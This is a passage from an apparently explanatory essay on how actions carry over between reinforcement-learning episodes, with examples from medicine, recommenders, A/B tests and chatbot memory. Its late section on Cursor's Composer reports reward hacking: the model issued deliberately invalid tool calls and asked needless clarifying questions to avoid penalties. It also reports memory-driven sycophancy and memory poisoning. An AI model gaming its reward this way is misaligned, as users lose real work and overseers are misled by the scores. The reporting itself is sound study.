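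Resistance might also spread between villages. Srivathsan, Arzika and colleagues (2026), in *Geographic spillover of antimicrobial resistance from mass distribution of azithromycin*, counted the azithromycin doses given around each monitored village in MORDOR, weighting nearby doses more heavily. If resistance had spread, placebo villages surrounded by heavy treatment should have had more of it. After two years they did not (correlation −0.05). This is reassuring, but it rests on 15 placebo villages, and the unexplained rise in resistant pneumococcus in those villages came in the following year.

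Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Juma and colleagues cite a study in Malawi in which resistance stayed high for up to three and a half years after treatment and may have spread to untreated people. Spillover should be weaker in these programmes than in a hospital, because a village programme gives single doses, months apart, to a small part of the population. In an intensive care unit, many patients take antibiotics every day and share the same staff, equipment and air.

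### A benefit that spreads

A later trial in Niger, AVENIR, compared three policies in 3,000 communities: azithromycin for all children aged 1 to 59 months, azithromycin only for infants under one, and placebo. Doan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Mass azithromycin distribution and antibiotic resistance in the gut and nasopharynx*, measured resistance in 150 of the communities after two years.

Macrolide resistance genes in the gut were 1.16 times as abundant in communities where all the children received azithromycin as in those where they received a placebo (interval 1.06 to 1.28). Treating only infants made no detectable difference (1.04 times, 0.94 to 1.15). In the nose and throat, the ratio for treating all children was 2.14, but the interval includes 1 (0.93 to 4.99). The gut effect is far smaller than the sevenfold difference in MORDOR. Doan, Yan and colleagues attribute this partly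 to higher resistance in all the communities by then, and add that spillover between communities may have made the effect look smaller.

AVENIR also provides the clearest sign in these trials that treating one child benefits another. Infants received azithromycin under both active policies, but their death rate was 17% lower where older children received it too. Unless the difference was due to chance, it came from treating the older children, who presumably passed on fewer infections.

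In 2020, the World Health Organization recommended that programmes treat only infants, to limit resistance. In AVENIR, that policy did not measurably increase resistance, but it did not significantly reduce deaths either. A learner that scored each older child's treatment only by that child's outcome would undervalue the drug, because it would not count the infants' lives saved by treating older children.

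### A ward that shares its bacteria

One response is to model the shared bacteria. *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship in a Simulated Hospital Ward* (Lee and Liu, 2026) simulates 200 patients for 30 days. Initially, 20% have an infection, and half of those infections are mostly resistant. Bacteria spread by contact and through the environment. Each day the learner chooses one of three imaginary drugs (narrow-spectrum, intermediate or broad-spectrum) for each patient. It learns by proximal policy optimization, a standard method that adjusts a policy in small steps towards higher reward.

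The reward for patient $i$ adds a score for treatment and subtracts penalties for resistance, cost and failure to cure. The resistance penalty, before weighting, is

$$R_{\text{resist}} = 0.4\left(\rho_i + 20\,\rho_p^{2}\right),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the resistant share of the patient's own bacteria and $\rho_p$ is the average of that share across the ward. Suppose the ward average is 50% and one patient's bacteria go from fully susceptible to fully resistant. That patient's own term rises by 0.4. The ward term rises by about 0.04 for each of the 200 patients, or 8 in total. A reward without the ward term would therefore leave out about 95% of the penalty.

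Lee and Liu compared the trained policy with random prescribing over 50 simulated months. On day 30, the average resistant share across the ward was 48.24% with the trained policy and 62.63% with random prescribing. Of the patients who were infected at any point, 48.18% met the model's definition of a cure with the trained policy, compared with 32.85% with random prescribing. A patient counts as cured if the bacterial load falls below a threshold once, even if it rises again later.

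The trained policy achieved this while choosing the broad-spectrum drug in 56.61% of decisions, compared with 33.50% under random prescribing. Hospitals usually try to do the opposite, but the result follows from the model's default settings. Under those settings, the other two drugs only slow the growth of a light resistant infection, while the broad-spectrum drug shrinks it by about 5% a day in all but mild cases. Even at that rate, the resistant infections present at the start would need about 46 days to reach the cure threshold, and the simulation ends after 30.

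Lee and Liu also tried two fixed rules, one that matches the strength of the drug to the severity of the infection and one that bans the broad-spectrum drug. Both led to more resistance and fewer cures than three other learned policies, which were trained with different resistance penalties. Lee and Liu plot these results but don't tabulate them. The ban was bound to do poorly because only the banned drug can shrink a resistant infection in their model.

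Those three policies used multipliers of 0.2, 1.5 and 3.5 on the resistance penalty, compared with 0.4 in the main experiment. Surprisingly, the policy with the largest penalty ended with the most resistance and the fewest cures of the three. It had almost stopped using the broad-spectrum drug, and Lee and Liu suggest that severe infections then lasted longer and had more time to spread.

That explains why the policy did badly, but not why training produced it. If training found the best policy each time, raising the weight on a penalty could not increase the total penalty. So either training did not find the best policy, or the policy reduced the month's total penalty but left more resistance on the last day. Lee and Liu trained only one policy at each setting, so the result could also be due to chance differences between training runs. Designers who include a harm in the reward still need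 to check that the learner reduces it.

Each episode in this simulation covers a whole ward for 30 days rather than a single patient, so the learner can account for carryover between patients. The ward then resets, and the next episode starts with new infections that don't depend on the last one. In a real ward, the bacteria present on day 30 are still there on day 31. Because of the reset, the policy isn't rewarded for protecting patients after the final day. The model also has no admissions, so no new patient occupies a contaminated bed, and it isn't calibrated to a real hospital.

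### Doctors who get used to AI

Patients can affect each other through their doctor even if they never share a room. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor who comes to rely on the AI with some patients may be less attentive with later patients when it is off.

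In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. After the centres introduced AI, they used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the AI caused the whole drop, doctors missed adenomas in about 39 patients in whom they would otherwise have found at least one.

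The design can't establish that AI use caused the decline. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. The decline remained after adjustment for age and sex, but other changes between autumn and winter could have contributed. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

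If the effect is real, it also makes the trials that support the AI harder to interpret. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. If using the AI had already lowered the doctors' unassisted detection rate by 6 points, such a trial would still report a gain of 8.1 points, but the gain over the same doctors before they had ever used AI would be only 2.1. Randomising patients doesn't remove this problem, because the same doctors treat both groups.

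A Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer and did not find a loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report on 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

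| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The results are still compatible with a fall of about 5 points among the experienced doctors. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed. This study also had no comparison group.

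*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* discusses another colonoscopy study and calls it a reassuring signal. The Polish result is a reason to keep measuring how doctors perform without AI, but it is too early to assume that they generally get worse.

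### Records that a model has changed

A prediction model can affect later models through medical records, even when patients and doctors stay the same. Hospitals use these models to identify patients who are likely to deteriorate, so that doctors can treat them early. If the treatment works, the next model learns from records in which those patients did well.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients a year arrive with a certain warning sign. Of these, 30% deteriorate without early treatment and 10% deteriorate with it, the same rate as among patients without the sign. Doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 20%.

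1. The first model learns from old records and predicts a risk of 30%. Doctors treat all 1,000 patients, and 100 deteriorate.
2. The hospital trains a second model on that year's records. The sign now appears harmless, so the model predicts 10%. Doctors stop treating these patients early, and 300 deteriorate.
3. A third model learns from the second year and predicts 30% again.

If the hospital retrains every year on only the latest records, it has 200 extra deteriorations every second year. Prescribers in Chen and Fu's model similarly alternate between prescribing too much and too little when they respond slowly to resistance.

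No single prediction for these patients can be accurate once doctors act on it. When the predicted risk is above 20%, doctors treat the patients and 10% deteriorate, but when it is below 20%, 30% deteriorate. The hospital therefore has no performatively stable model. In the records collected while doctors used the first model, its predictions look badly wrong because they were three times the observed risk, although its use prevented 200 deteriorations.

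The patients in this example meet both reset conditions, because each year's arrivals are equally ill and respond to treatment in the same way. The error occurs because the model learns from signs and outcomes but ignores the treatment in between. A reinforcement learner that recorded early treatment as an action would avoid the second model's mistake. But if doctors treat every patient with the sign, the new records contain no untreated patients for comparison, and the hospital has to rely on older records, which are useful only while they still describe the patients who arrive.

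## Recommender users who return, leave and share training data

Recommender systems choose the videos, articles or products that people see, and deal with the same people far more often than a hospital does. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a short-video platform in China that recommends about 400 videos a day to a typical user. A designer can treat each recommendation, each session or a user's whole time on the platform as an episode.

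### Clicks, sessions and whole users

Suppose a news site can recommend sensational or sober articles. Users click on 50% of the sensational ones and 40% of the sober ones. Half of the users who don't click on a sensational article leave the site for good, compared with a fifth of those who don't click on a sober one.

Sensational articles get 0.5 clicks per recommendation and sober ones get 0.4, so sensational articles are better if each recommendation is an episode. Sober articles are better if each user is an episode, because users who see only sober articles stay longer. They stay for 8.3 recommendations on average and click on 3.3, while users who see only sensational articles leave after 4 and click on 2.

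In a small case study in *WatchLens* (2026), which describes a platform for video recommendation experiments, people watched longer when the system recommended videos from the current video's category than when it mixed five categories. A learner that treated each session as an episode and was rewarded for watch time would therefore choose same-category recommendations, even if they made people less likely to come back the next day.

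| Episode | What the reward can count | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | The click | A session cut short, boredom, a user who leaves for good |
| One session | Everything until the user closes the app | Habits and tastes that the user brings to the next session, a user who never returns |
| Whole time on the platform | Later sessions and the final departure | Effects on other people, and harm that usage data don't show, such as lost sleep |

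### What one session passes to the next

Luo and colleagues measured how long the effects of a very small change can last. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform tried to reduce late-night use with short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. For a random 10% of users, it ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user had received one.

The campaign had the opposite of the intended effect. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 controls and found that night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group during the campaign and still 3.6% higher eight weeks afterward. If each session is an episode, almost all of this extra use falls in episodes that did not include the original video.

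This violates the reset if these users developed a new taste or a habit of staying up, because they then arrived at later sessions in a different state and condition 1 failed. If the recommender only learned more about what they already liked, later sessions could still have started from the same state.

Luo and colleagues favour the first explanation. In their account, the system had rarely shown some users celebrity videos, so it had no data showing that they liked them until the campaign made it recommend them. The campaign's ranking change didn't cover live streams, and viewing of those stayed the same, which counts against the idea that users became more attached to the app.

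Over the following eight weeks, however, celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by only 0.6% in relative terms, while the share for games rose by 3.9%. That is odd if the system mainly learned that these users liked celebrities. More viewing at night could itself have changed the mix. Users also became more likely to watch what the system recommended in almost every category, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully exclude a change in the users themselves. Under either explanation, a learner rewarded for usage would receive a higher reward.

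Recommendations can also affect what people believe they like. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models consumers who discover their tastes only through experience, so what they learn depends on which products a platform has shown them, and in which combinations. When one product surprises them, they change what they expect from other products.

Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts*, put this kind of memory into the decision process. In one of their examples, a system asks a user to rate items, and the user is more likely to answer when more engaged. Engagement $g$ changes after each item according to

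$$g_{t+1} = \alpha\, g_t + \beta\, u_t,$$

where $u_t$ describes how the user feels about the item, $\beta$ is the user's sensitivity, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the past remains. Suppose $u_t$ is 1 for a liked item and −1 for a disliked one, and $\beta$ is 1. With $\alpha = 0.9$, five liked items are enough to cancel the effect of ten disliked ones. With $\alpha = 1$, it takes ten.

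The learner doesn't observe engagement directly and has to estimate how each item affects it. The formula replaces the full list of past recommendations with one running total, which avoids exponential growth in the number of possible histories.

The regret bound still assumes a restart, because every episode begins with an empty history. If each user is one episode, the history includes earlier sessions, but the bound grows like $H^3\sqrt{K}$ for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, times several other factors. For users with 50 sessions each, switching from session episodes to user episodes multiplies the bound by about 17,700, compared with 50 for the standard bound discussed earlier. With 100 recommendations per user, the bound would fall below the largest possible regret only after 100 million users, even ignoring the other factors.

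### Users who leave for good

*Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) treats each user as one episode whose length depends on how well the system does. The $T$ users arrive one after another.

1. A new user arrives. The user's type is a random draw from a fixed distribution, and the system can't see it.
2. The system recommends an item from one of several categories.
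3. The user clicks with a probability that depends on the category and the user's type. A click earns a reward of 1, and the user stays for another recommendation.
4. If the user doesn't click, the system earns nothing, and the user may leave forever. The probability of leaving also depends on the category and the type.
5. Once the user leaves, the episode ends and the next user arrives.

When all users are of one type, the best policy is to keep recommending a single category. If $P$ is the probability of a click and $\Lambda$ is the probability that a user who doesn't click leaves, the best category is the one with the largest value of

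$$\frac{P}{\Lambda\,(1-P)},$$

which is the expected number of clicks before the user leaves. The news site example used this calculation.

When there are several types of user, the system also has to infer each user's type. Ben-Porat and colleagues give an example with two types, in which every user leaves after the first recommendation they don't click.

| | Type x (40% of users) | Type y (60% of users) |
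|---|---|---|
| Clicks on category 1 | 50% | 28% |
| Clicks on category 2 | 40% | 39% |

Always recommending category 1 yields about 0.633 clicks per user, and always recommending category 2 yields about 0.650. The best policy starts with category 2 and switches to category 1 from the seventh recommendation. Type x users are slightly more likely to click on category 2, so each click slightly raises the probability that the user is type x. After six clicks, that probability has risen from 40% to about 44%, which is enough to justify the switch.

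A system that considers only single-category policies will never find this policy, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of users. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that the best policy for two types and two categories needs at most one switch. Their algorithm lists about $\ln T$ such policies, with different switching points, and treats each as an arm. For each new user, it picks the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of clicks per user, runs it until the user leaves, and updates the estimate. The expected regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T}\ln T$.

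This guarantee is of little use in the example. Only about 1 user in 270 stays long enough to see the switch, so always recommending category 2 loses fewer than 20 clicks over a million users. The bound for the learning algorithm, ignoring constants, is about 13,800 clicks, and it stays above the loss from always recommending category 2 until there are nearly three trillion users. The algorithm is more useful when nobody knows in advance which category is better, since always recommending category 1 would lose about 17,000 clicks over the same million users.

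The theorem also depends on users leaving at the first recommendation they don't click. Ben-Porat and colleagues defer to future work the case of two user types who only sometimes leave when they don't click.

### Why a lost user need not ruin the guarantee

A user's departure is irreversible, like the low-reward state in the "Heaven or Hell" problem, but the regret is still sublinear because each departure affects only one episode. The next user's type comes from the same distribution, and that user has no memory of how the system treated others. The loss from one user is also limited. If every user leaves at the first recommendation they don't click, and no click probability exceeds 0.9, even the best policy averages at most 9 clicks per user.

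Treating the whole user as the episode also fixes the accounting problem described earlier, where a learner could reduce its regret by driving users away. The learner affects the number of visits but not the number of users, $T$. When a user leaves early, the clicks that the best policy would have earned from that user still count as regret.

If users who leave warn others, the loss extends beyond their own episodes. Suppose each user who leaves unhappy persuades two people not to join, and each of them would have been worth as much as the user who left. The true loss is then three times the recorded one, because the formula adds up regret only over users who arrive. If the people they warn join anyway but are quicker to leave, later users no longer start in the same condition as earlier ones, and the proof doesn't apply.

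A limited supply of users causes a different problem. If the two-category system served a professional association with 5,000 members, the bound, ignoring constants, would allow a regret of about 600 clicks. That is 0.12 per user, compared with the 0.65 per user that the best policy earns. More users would lower the average regret, but the association has no more. Because the system learns what users want by losing them, it could have none left by the time it finishes learning.

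### Two algorithms that share training data

Users who never meet can still affect each other through the recommender. When one person watches a new video to the end, the system may recommend it to similar people. For a single learner, this is ordinary learning and doesn't break the reset, but it is a problem when a company wants to compare two learners.

Companies usually make this comparison with an A/B test, which randomly assigns some users to a new algorithm and the rest to the old one. Both algorithms often keep training on data from all the users. When they do, the test measures how well each algorithm performs while also learning from the other's users, but the company wants to know how well each would perform alone. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this error symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*.

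Their model gives user $i$ the outcome

$$Y_i = \beta_{z_i} + \sum_j w_{ij}\,\gamma_{z_i z_j},$$

leaving out a term for the number of items available. Here $z_i$ is the algorithm that serves user $i$ (0 for old, 1 for new), and $\beta_{z_i}$ is how well that algorithm does without data from other users. The weight $w_{ij}$ measures how relevant user $j$'s data is to user $i$, and $\gamma_{z_i z_j}$ is how much user $i$'s algorithm gains from data that user $j$'s algorithm produced.

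Suppose the weights for each user add up to 1, and each algorithm's data is equally useful to both algorithms. The old algorithm recommends many new items, so its data is worth 0.10. The new one recommends proven items, so its data is worth 0.02. Base performance is 0.50 for the old algorithm and 0.53 for the new one.

| | Old algorithm | New algorithm | Measured or true advantage of the new one |
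|---|---|---|---|
| In a 50/50 test with shared data | 0.56 | 0.59 | +0.03 |
| Serving everyone alone | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 |

The new algorithm performs better in the test, and the company launches it to everyone. Performance then drops from 0.60 to 0.55 because no algorithm is trying new items any more. Running the test on more users wouldn't reduce the error of 0.08, which comes from the shared data, not chance.

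Brennan and colleagues also simulated 100 users choosing among 1,000 items over 100 periods, with ten new items added in each period. They paired four algorithms: one that always recommended the best item, one that recommended at random, and two that used similarities between items or between users. In the worst cases, the test overstated how often users accepted an algorithm's recommendations nearly tenfold. In many cases the error shrank as the algorithm served a larger share of the users, as one would expect if it had relied on its competitor's exploration.

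Brennan and colleagues' field evidence comes from a large recommender system that assigned whole countries to an algorithm promoting recently published content. People in countries that kept the old algorithm also watched more recent content if their viewing overlapped heavily with that of treated countries. Among treated countries, overlap with other treated countries made almost no difference. Shared training data would produce this pattern, but countries with similar viewing may also share a language or follow the same trends. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their before-and-after comparison isn't fully rigorous.

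A recent test in online advertising shows how hard the effect is to isolate. Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026), in *BAFF*, studied a system that bids for advertising space and learns only from the auctions it wins. They first ran one model on all the traffic for two days to get a reference free of other models' data. A version trained on pooled data later paid 9.73 per click in local currency, compared with 19.58 for the reference. A test with pooled data would therefore have underestimated the model's cost per click by about half.

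Data sharing may not explain the whole difference. A version trained only on its own data paid 10.74, almost as far from the reference as the pooled version. That version had less data to learn from, and both it and the pooled version trained on different days from the reference. The comparison covered one advertiser for three days, and the 95% intervals for the reference (13.33 to 32.16) and the pooled version (5.95 to 20.08) overlap.

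The sleep-reminder experiment has the same weakness, because the platform trained its recommender on data from both groups. Luo and colleagues argue that any leakage would have made the control group behave more like the treatment group, so the true effect may be larger than they measured.

### When the test picks the wrong algorithm

A company may not mind if a test gets the size of an improvement wrong, provided the test picks the better algorithm. In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) work out when a test will pick the better one. In their model, two users arrive at each step, one for each algorithm, and both algorithms learn from both users' results.

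A greedy algorithm always chooses the option with the best average so far. Suppose two options succeed 80% and 20% of the time, and the algorithm tries each once. There is a 4% chance that the good option fails and the bad one succeeds. The good option's average is then 0 and the bad option's average always stays above 0, so the algorithm never tries the good option again. From then on, it loses an average of 0.6 successes per user. Averaged over all runs, the loss is at least 0.024 successes per user, or about 24,000 over a million users.

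In a test against an algorithm that explores, the greedy algorithm uses the other algorithm's results and soon corrects its mistake. Li and colleagues prove that its expected regret then stays below a constant, however many users arrive. The exploring algorithm's regret grows at least in proportion to $\log T$, because its users receive the experimental recommendations. On average, the test therefore favours the greedy algorithm, although it performs much worse when it runs alone.

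The test correctly identifies the better algorithm when the worse one explores too much. Even with shared data, the worse algorithm still gives its users unnecessary experimental recommendations, so it does worse both in the test and when run alone. Li and colleagues prove this for two common families of exploring algorithms. Tests with shared data are therefore least reliable for algorithms that explore too little, and a company that launches whatever wins could remove the exploration that its earlier winners depended on.

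Li and colleagues propose a check based on the gradual launch many companies already use. If average performance across all users falls as the apparent winner receives more of the traffic, the wrong algorithm may have won the test. The check can give a false alarm if performance falls for an unrelated reason, such as a holiday. It can also detect a mistake late, since a small share of exploring traffic may be enough to keep the greedy algorithm performing well until the last stage of the launch. Separating the two algorithms' data avoids the problem but leaves each with less to learn from.

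The error can also go in the opposite direction. In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025), Zheng and Zhao, who work at the games platform Roblox, define the error as the effect measured in the test minus the effect of a full launch. They argue that it usually favours the existing system, which has shaped users' habits, the popularity of items and most of the training data.

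Zheng and Zhao give two examples. A new format for thumbnails, the small images that advertise each item, showed no clear benefit in tests before two stages of its launch, but had a positive effect after each. Changes to the ranking algorithm showed small gains in tests and consistently larger ones after launch. Zheng and Zhao don't report the sizes of these effects, and a comparison made after launch can also reflect other changes on the platform. One of their explanations for the thumbnail result is that creators redesigned their images to suit the new format, which they had little reason to do while only a few users could see it.

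## Chatbot conversations linked by memory and retraining

A chatbot can begin every conversation with no trace of the last one, whereas a video platform can't erase a viewer's habits between sessions. If the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine its replies) stay fixed, the service stores nothing when a conversation ends, and the model has no tools for changing anything outside the chat, then each conversation starts from the company's standing instructions and the user's first message, regardless of what the model wrote in earlier conversations.

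This setup comes close to meeting conditions 1 and 2 when each conversation is with a new user. The conditions are harder to meet with returning users, because people remember what a chatbot told them last week even if the service has deleted it. The chatbot also doesn't learn while its weights are fixed, so the company gets clean, independent measurements of one policy but no improvement until the next version.

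The best-known assistants now store memories and can work with users' files and accounts. At least one company has retrained its model several times a day.

### What assistants keep between conversations

OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT in April 2024, at first to store facts from a chat that seemed worth saving. A year later, a background process began to draw on the user's chat history as well. In June 2026 OpenAI released a more capable version, which combines material from many conversations and revises it as time passes. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, memory lets future conversations "start from shared context rather than from scratch", which is nearly the opposite of a reset between episodes.

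OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* also lists files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources of memory. Anthropic's assistant, Claude, has memory on by default for individual accounts. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude saves facts during a chat, so if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation can start with the new date. Deleting a chat doesn't delete the memories that came from it. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes similar features for Gemini.

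Users can still choose something close to a reset, but some of the settings work in only one direction.

| Type of chat | Draws on earlier chats | Can pass something to later chats |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat with memory on | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT temporary chat, personalised | Yes | No, unless the user saves it |
| ChatGPT temporary chat, unpersonalised | No, apart from rare safety uses | No, unless the user saves it |
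| Claude chat with memory turned off | No | Yes, if a later chat searches for it |

The middle column determines whether a chat meets condition 1. A Claude chat with memory turned off starts without memory of earlier chats, even if a later chat draws on it.

The episodic protocol lets the learner carry its knowledge from one episode to the next, but a chatbot's memory can be treated either as that knowledge or as part of the next episode's starting state, and the choice changes the regret. Suppose an assistant wrongly records that a user is vegetarian and suggests meatless dinners for a year. If the record counts as the learner's knowledge, the best policy doesn't have to rely on it, and every unwanted dinner adds to the regret. If the record is part of the starting state, the best policy has to work from the same false record and would also suggest meatless dinners, so the regret is zero.

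Current assistants are closer to the case with zero regret. They appear to insert memories as text before the user's question, and the model treats them as part of the conversation. Condition 1 then fails, and the regret can leave out the harm from a false memory. Condition 3 fails too, because the conversation that produced the false memory may have received a perfect rating.

### How often memories distort an answer

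*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 500 cases, each with a question and a list of 4 to 16 invented memories about the user. In 200 cases, the memories came from other parts of the user's life and had no bearing on the question. In another 200, the question called for an objective answer, but the memories included a belief or trait that could bias the model towards agreeing with the user, a form of sycophancy. In the other 100, a good answer required the memories.

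| Model | Irrelevant memories affected the answer | Memories led to undue agreement | Failed to use helpful memories properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 91% | 100% | 12% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

Pulipaka and colleagues built the cases with a search that favoured combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so these rates don't estimate how often ordinary chats go wrong. For the two kinds of harm, each model also answered three times, and a single bad answer counted as a failure. With one answer per question, the medians would be about 28% and 87%. A language model scored the answers and agreed with a human about whether an answer was a failure in roughly 78% of the cases they both judged. The tested models are about a year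 old.

The evidence that memories cause undue agreement is stronger. When Pulipaka and colleagues gave five of the models no memories, the average rate of undue agreement was about 30%. This figure may be too high, because the scoring model was still given the user's beliefs and could have scored coincidental agreement as deference. In a separate test on 50 questions, they replaced each user's memories with another user's. Undue agreement, which had ranged from 59% to 100% across models, fell to between 6% and 42%.

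Filtering memories can help restore the reset between conversations, but it also removes useful ones, such as the fact that a user is vegetarian. Pulipaka and colleagues tried passing on only memories whose wording was similar enough to the question. Under the strictest filter, irrelevant memories stopped affecting answers and undue agreement fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%.

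Treating each user as one episode would keep that user's memories within the episode, as it did for recommender users. OpenAI designs its memory system for use over several years, so those episodes would be very long. Different users' episodes would also need to be independent, which is doubtful once the assistant can change things that several people share.

### Files, repositories and accounts

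A wrong sentence in a chat does no further harm unless somebody acts on it, but an assistant with tools can act on its own mistakes. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes this as turning model mistakes into state changes. A small misreading of an instruction can alter data, change permissions or start an irreversible process. The next conversation that uses the same file or account starts from whatever the last one left, so condition 1 fails. If a permission changed, a command that worked before may now do nothing, so condition 2 fails as well.

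Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks a coding assistant on Monday to tidy the function that calculates prices. The new version is neater but always rounds down. The programmer praises it. On Thursday, a colleague asks the assistant to produce invoices. These use the function and come out a few cents short. The records show a success on Monday and a failure on Thursday, although Monday's conversation caused all the harm.

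Treating each user as an episode would miss the link, because two people were involved. The unit would have to be the repository, the shared store of the shop's code, much like the persistent workspace in Kim and colleagues' example. Repositories usually keep earlier versions, so the shop can undo the change once somebody finds it, but it can't take back invoices it has already sent.

Claude's memory covers both ordinary chats and Cowork, a feature that carries out tasks, so a fact saved during a task can turn up in a later chat. Kasneci and Kasneci warn in a perspective paper that malicious text can enter an assistant's memory through ordinary use, and that the assistant may later treat it as established knowledge. They don't estimate how often this happens.

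### Cursor's retraining loop

As with a recommender, retraining a model on its users' reactions doesn't by itself break the reset. It mainly makes conditions 3 and 5 more important, because the recorded rewards shape the next version and many people use each version before the next one is ready.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has published accounts of two such systems. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

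$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model therefore maximizes its reward by making no suggestion whenever the chance of acceptance is below 25%. After training with a more complicated reward, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted ones.

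The training method needs data from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect more data. Releasing a version and gathering data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. At the reported 400 million requests a day, 25 to 33 million arrive in that time. A regret bound that treats each request as an episode would need a term for this delay, though an unwanted suggestion wastes only a moment of a programmer's time.

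Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a similar loop in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The stakes are higher with Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks.

1. Users work with the current version, and Cursor records their responses.
2. Software converts the responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely.
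4. The new version goes through a set of tests, and Cursor releases it if it hasn't become noticeably worse.

The cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test, the share of the model's edits that persisted in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues don't report sample sizes or margins of error, which matter for changes this small.

Whether an edit persists is a sensible measure, because it covers what happens after the conversation ends and programmers tend to remove code they don't want. But the faulty price function would also count as a success until somebody noticed that the invoices were wrong.

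### Failures that escaped a penalty

Cursor's Composer model twice learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. In one case, it exploited the handling of tool calls, which the model must format correctly to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so those examples earned neither reward nor penalty. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

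If a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and the model has a 30% chance of completing a task, an honest attempt has an expected score of −0.4. A broken call scores 0, so training favours it even though the user gets nothing. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

The other failure was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Some questions are useful, but the reward never made asking another question score lower than making an edit. The rate of editing would have dropped sharply if Cursor hadn't changed the reward.

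Tab can withhold a suggestion when its confidence is low, because the programmer just keeps typing. An unnecessary question from Composer wastes the time of a programmer who asked for an edit, and the reward for edits did not include that loss. Both of Composer's failures violate condition 3, because they harmed the user more than the recorded loss showed. Regret calculated from the recorded rewards could have fallen while the service got worse.

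Jackson and colleagues reply that live training also makes such failures easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users notice that their work isn't done, so each attempt to exploit the reward becomes, in effect, a bug report. This is a good argument for failures that users can see, and a short cycle lets Cursor correct them quickly. But someone still has to review the evidence. Cursor found the decline in editing by monitoring how often the model edited, which the reward did not measure.

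Their argument also assumes that the reward accurately measures what users want, which is close to assuming condition 3. This can fail because users can't report a security flaw they haven't noticed. Most users of Composer respond within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect future models to work in the background for several hours at a time. They think feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result.

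### Learning from old conversations

Other systems learn from users' reactions offline. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, used WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In about 27% of messages, users tried their request again and gave some feedback on the previous reply, while only 1.25% of messages expressed praise or satisfaction.

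One method rewrites an unsatisfactory reply using the user's feedback and trains the model to prefer the new version. Another summarises a user's past conversations and trains the model to give replies that suit that person. In a small human study, people preferred the trained models to the original in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons.

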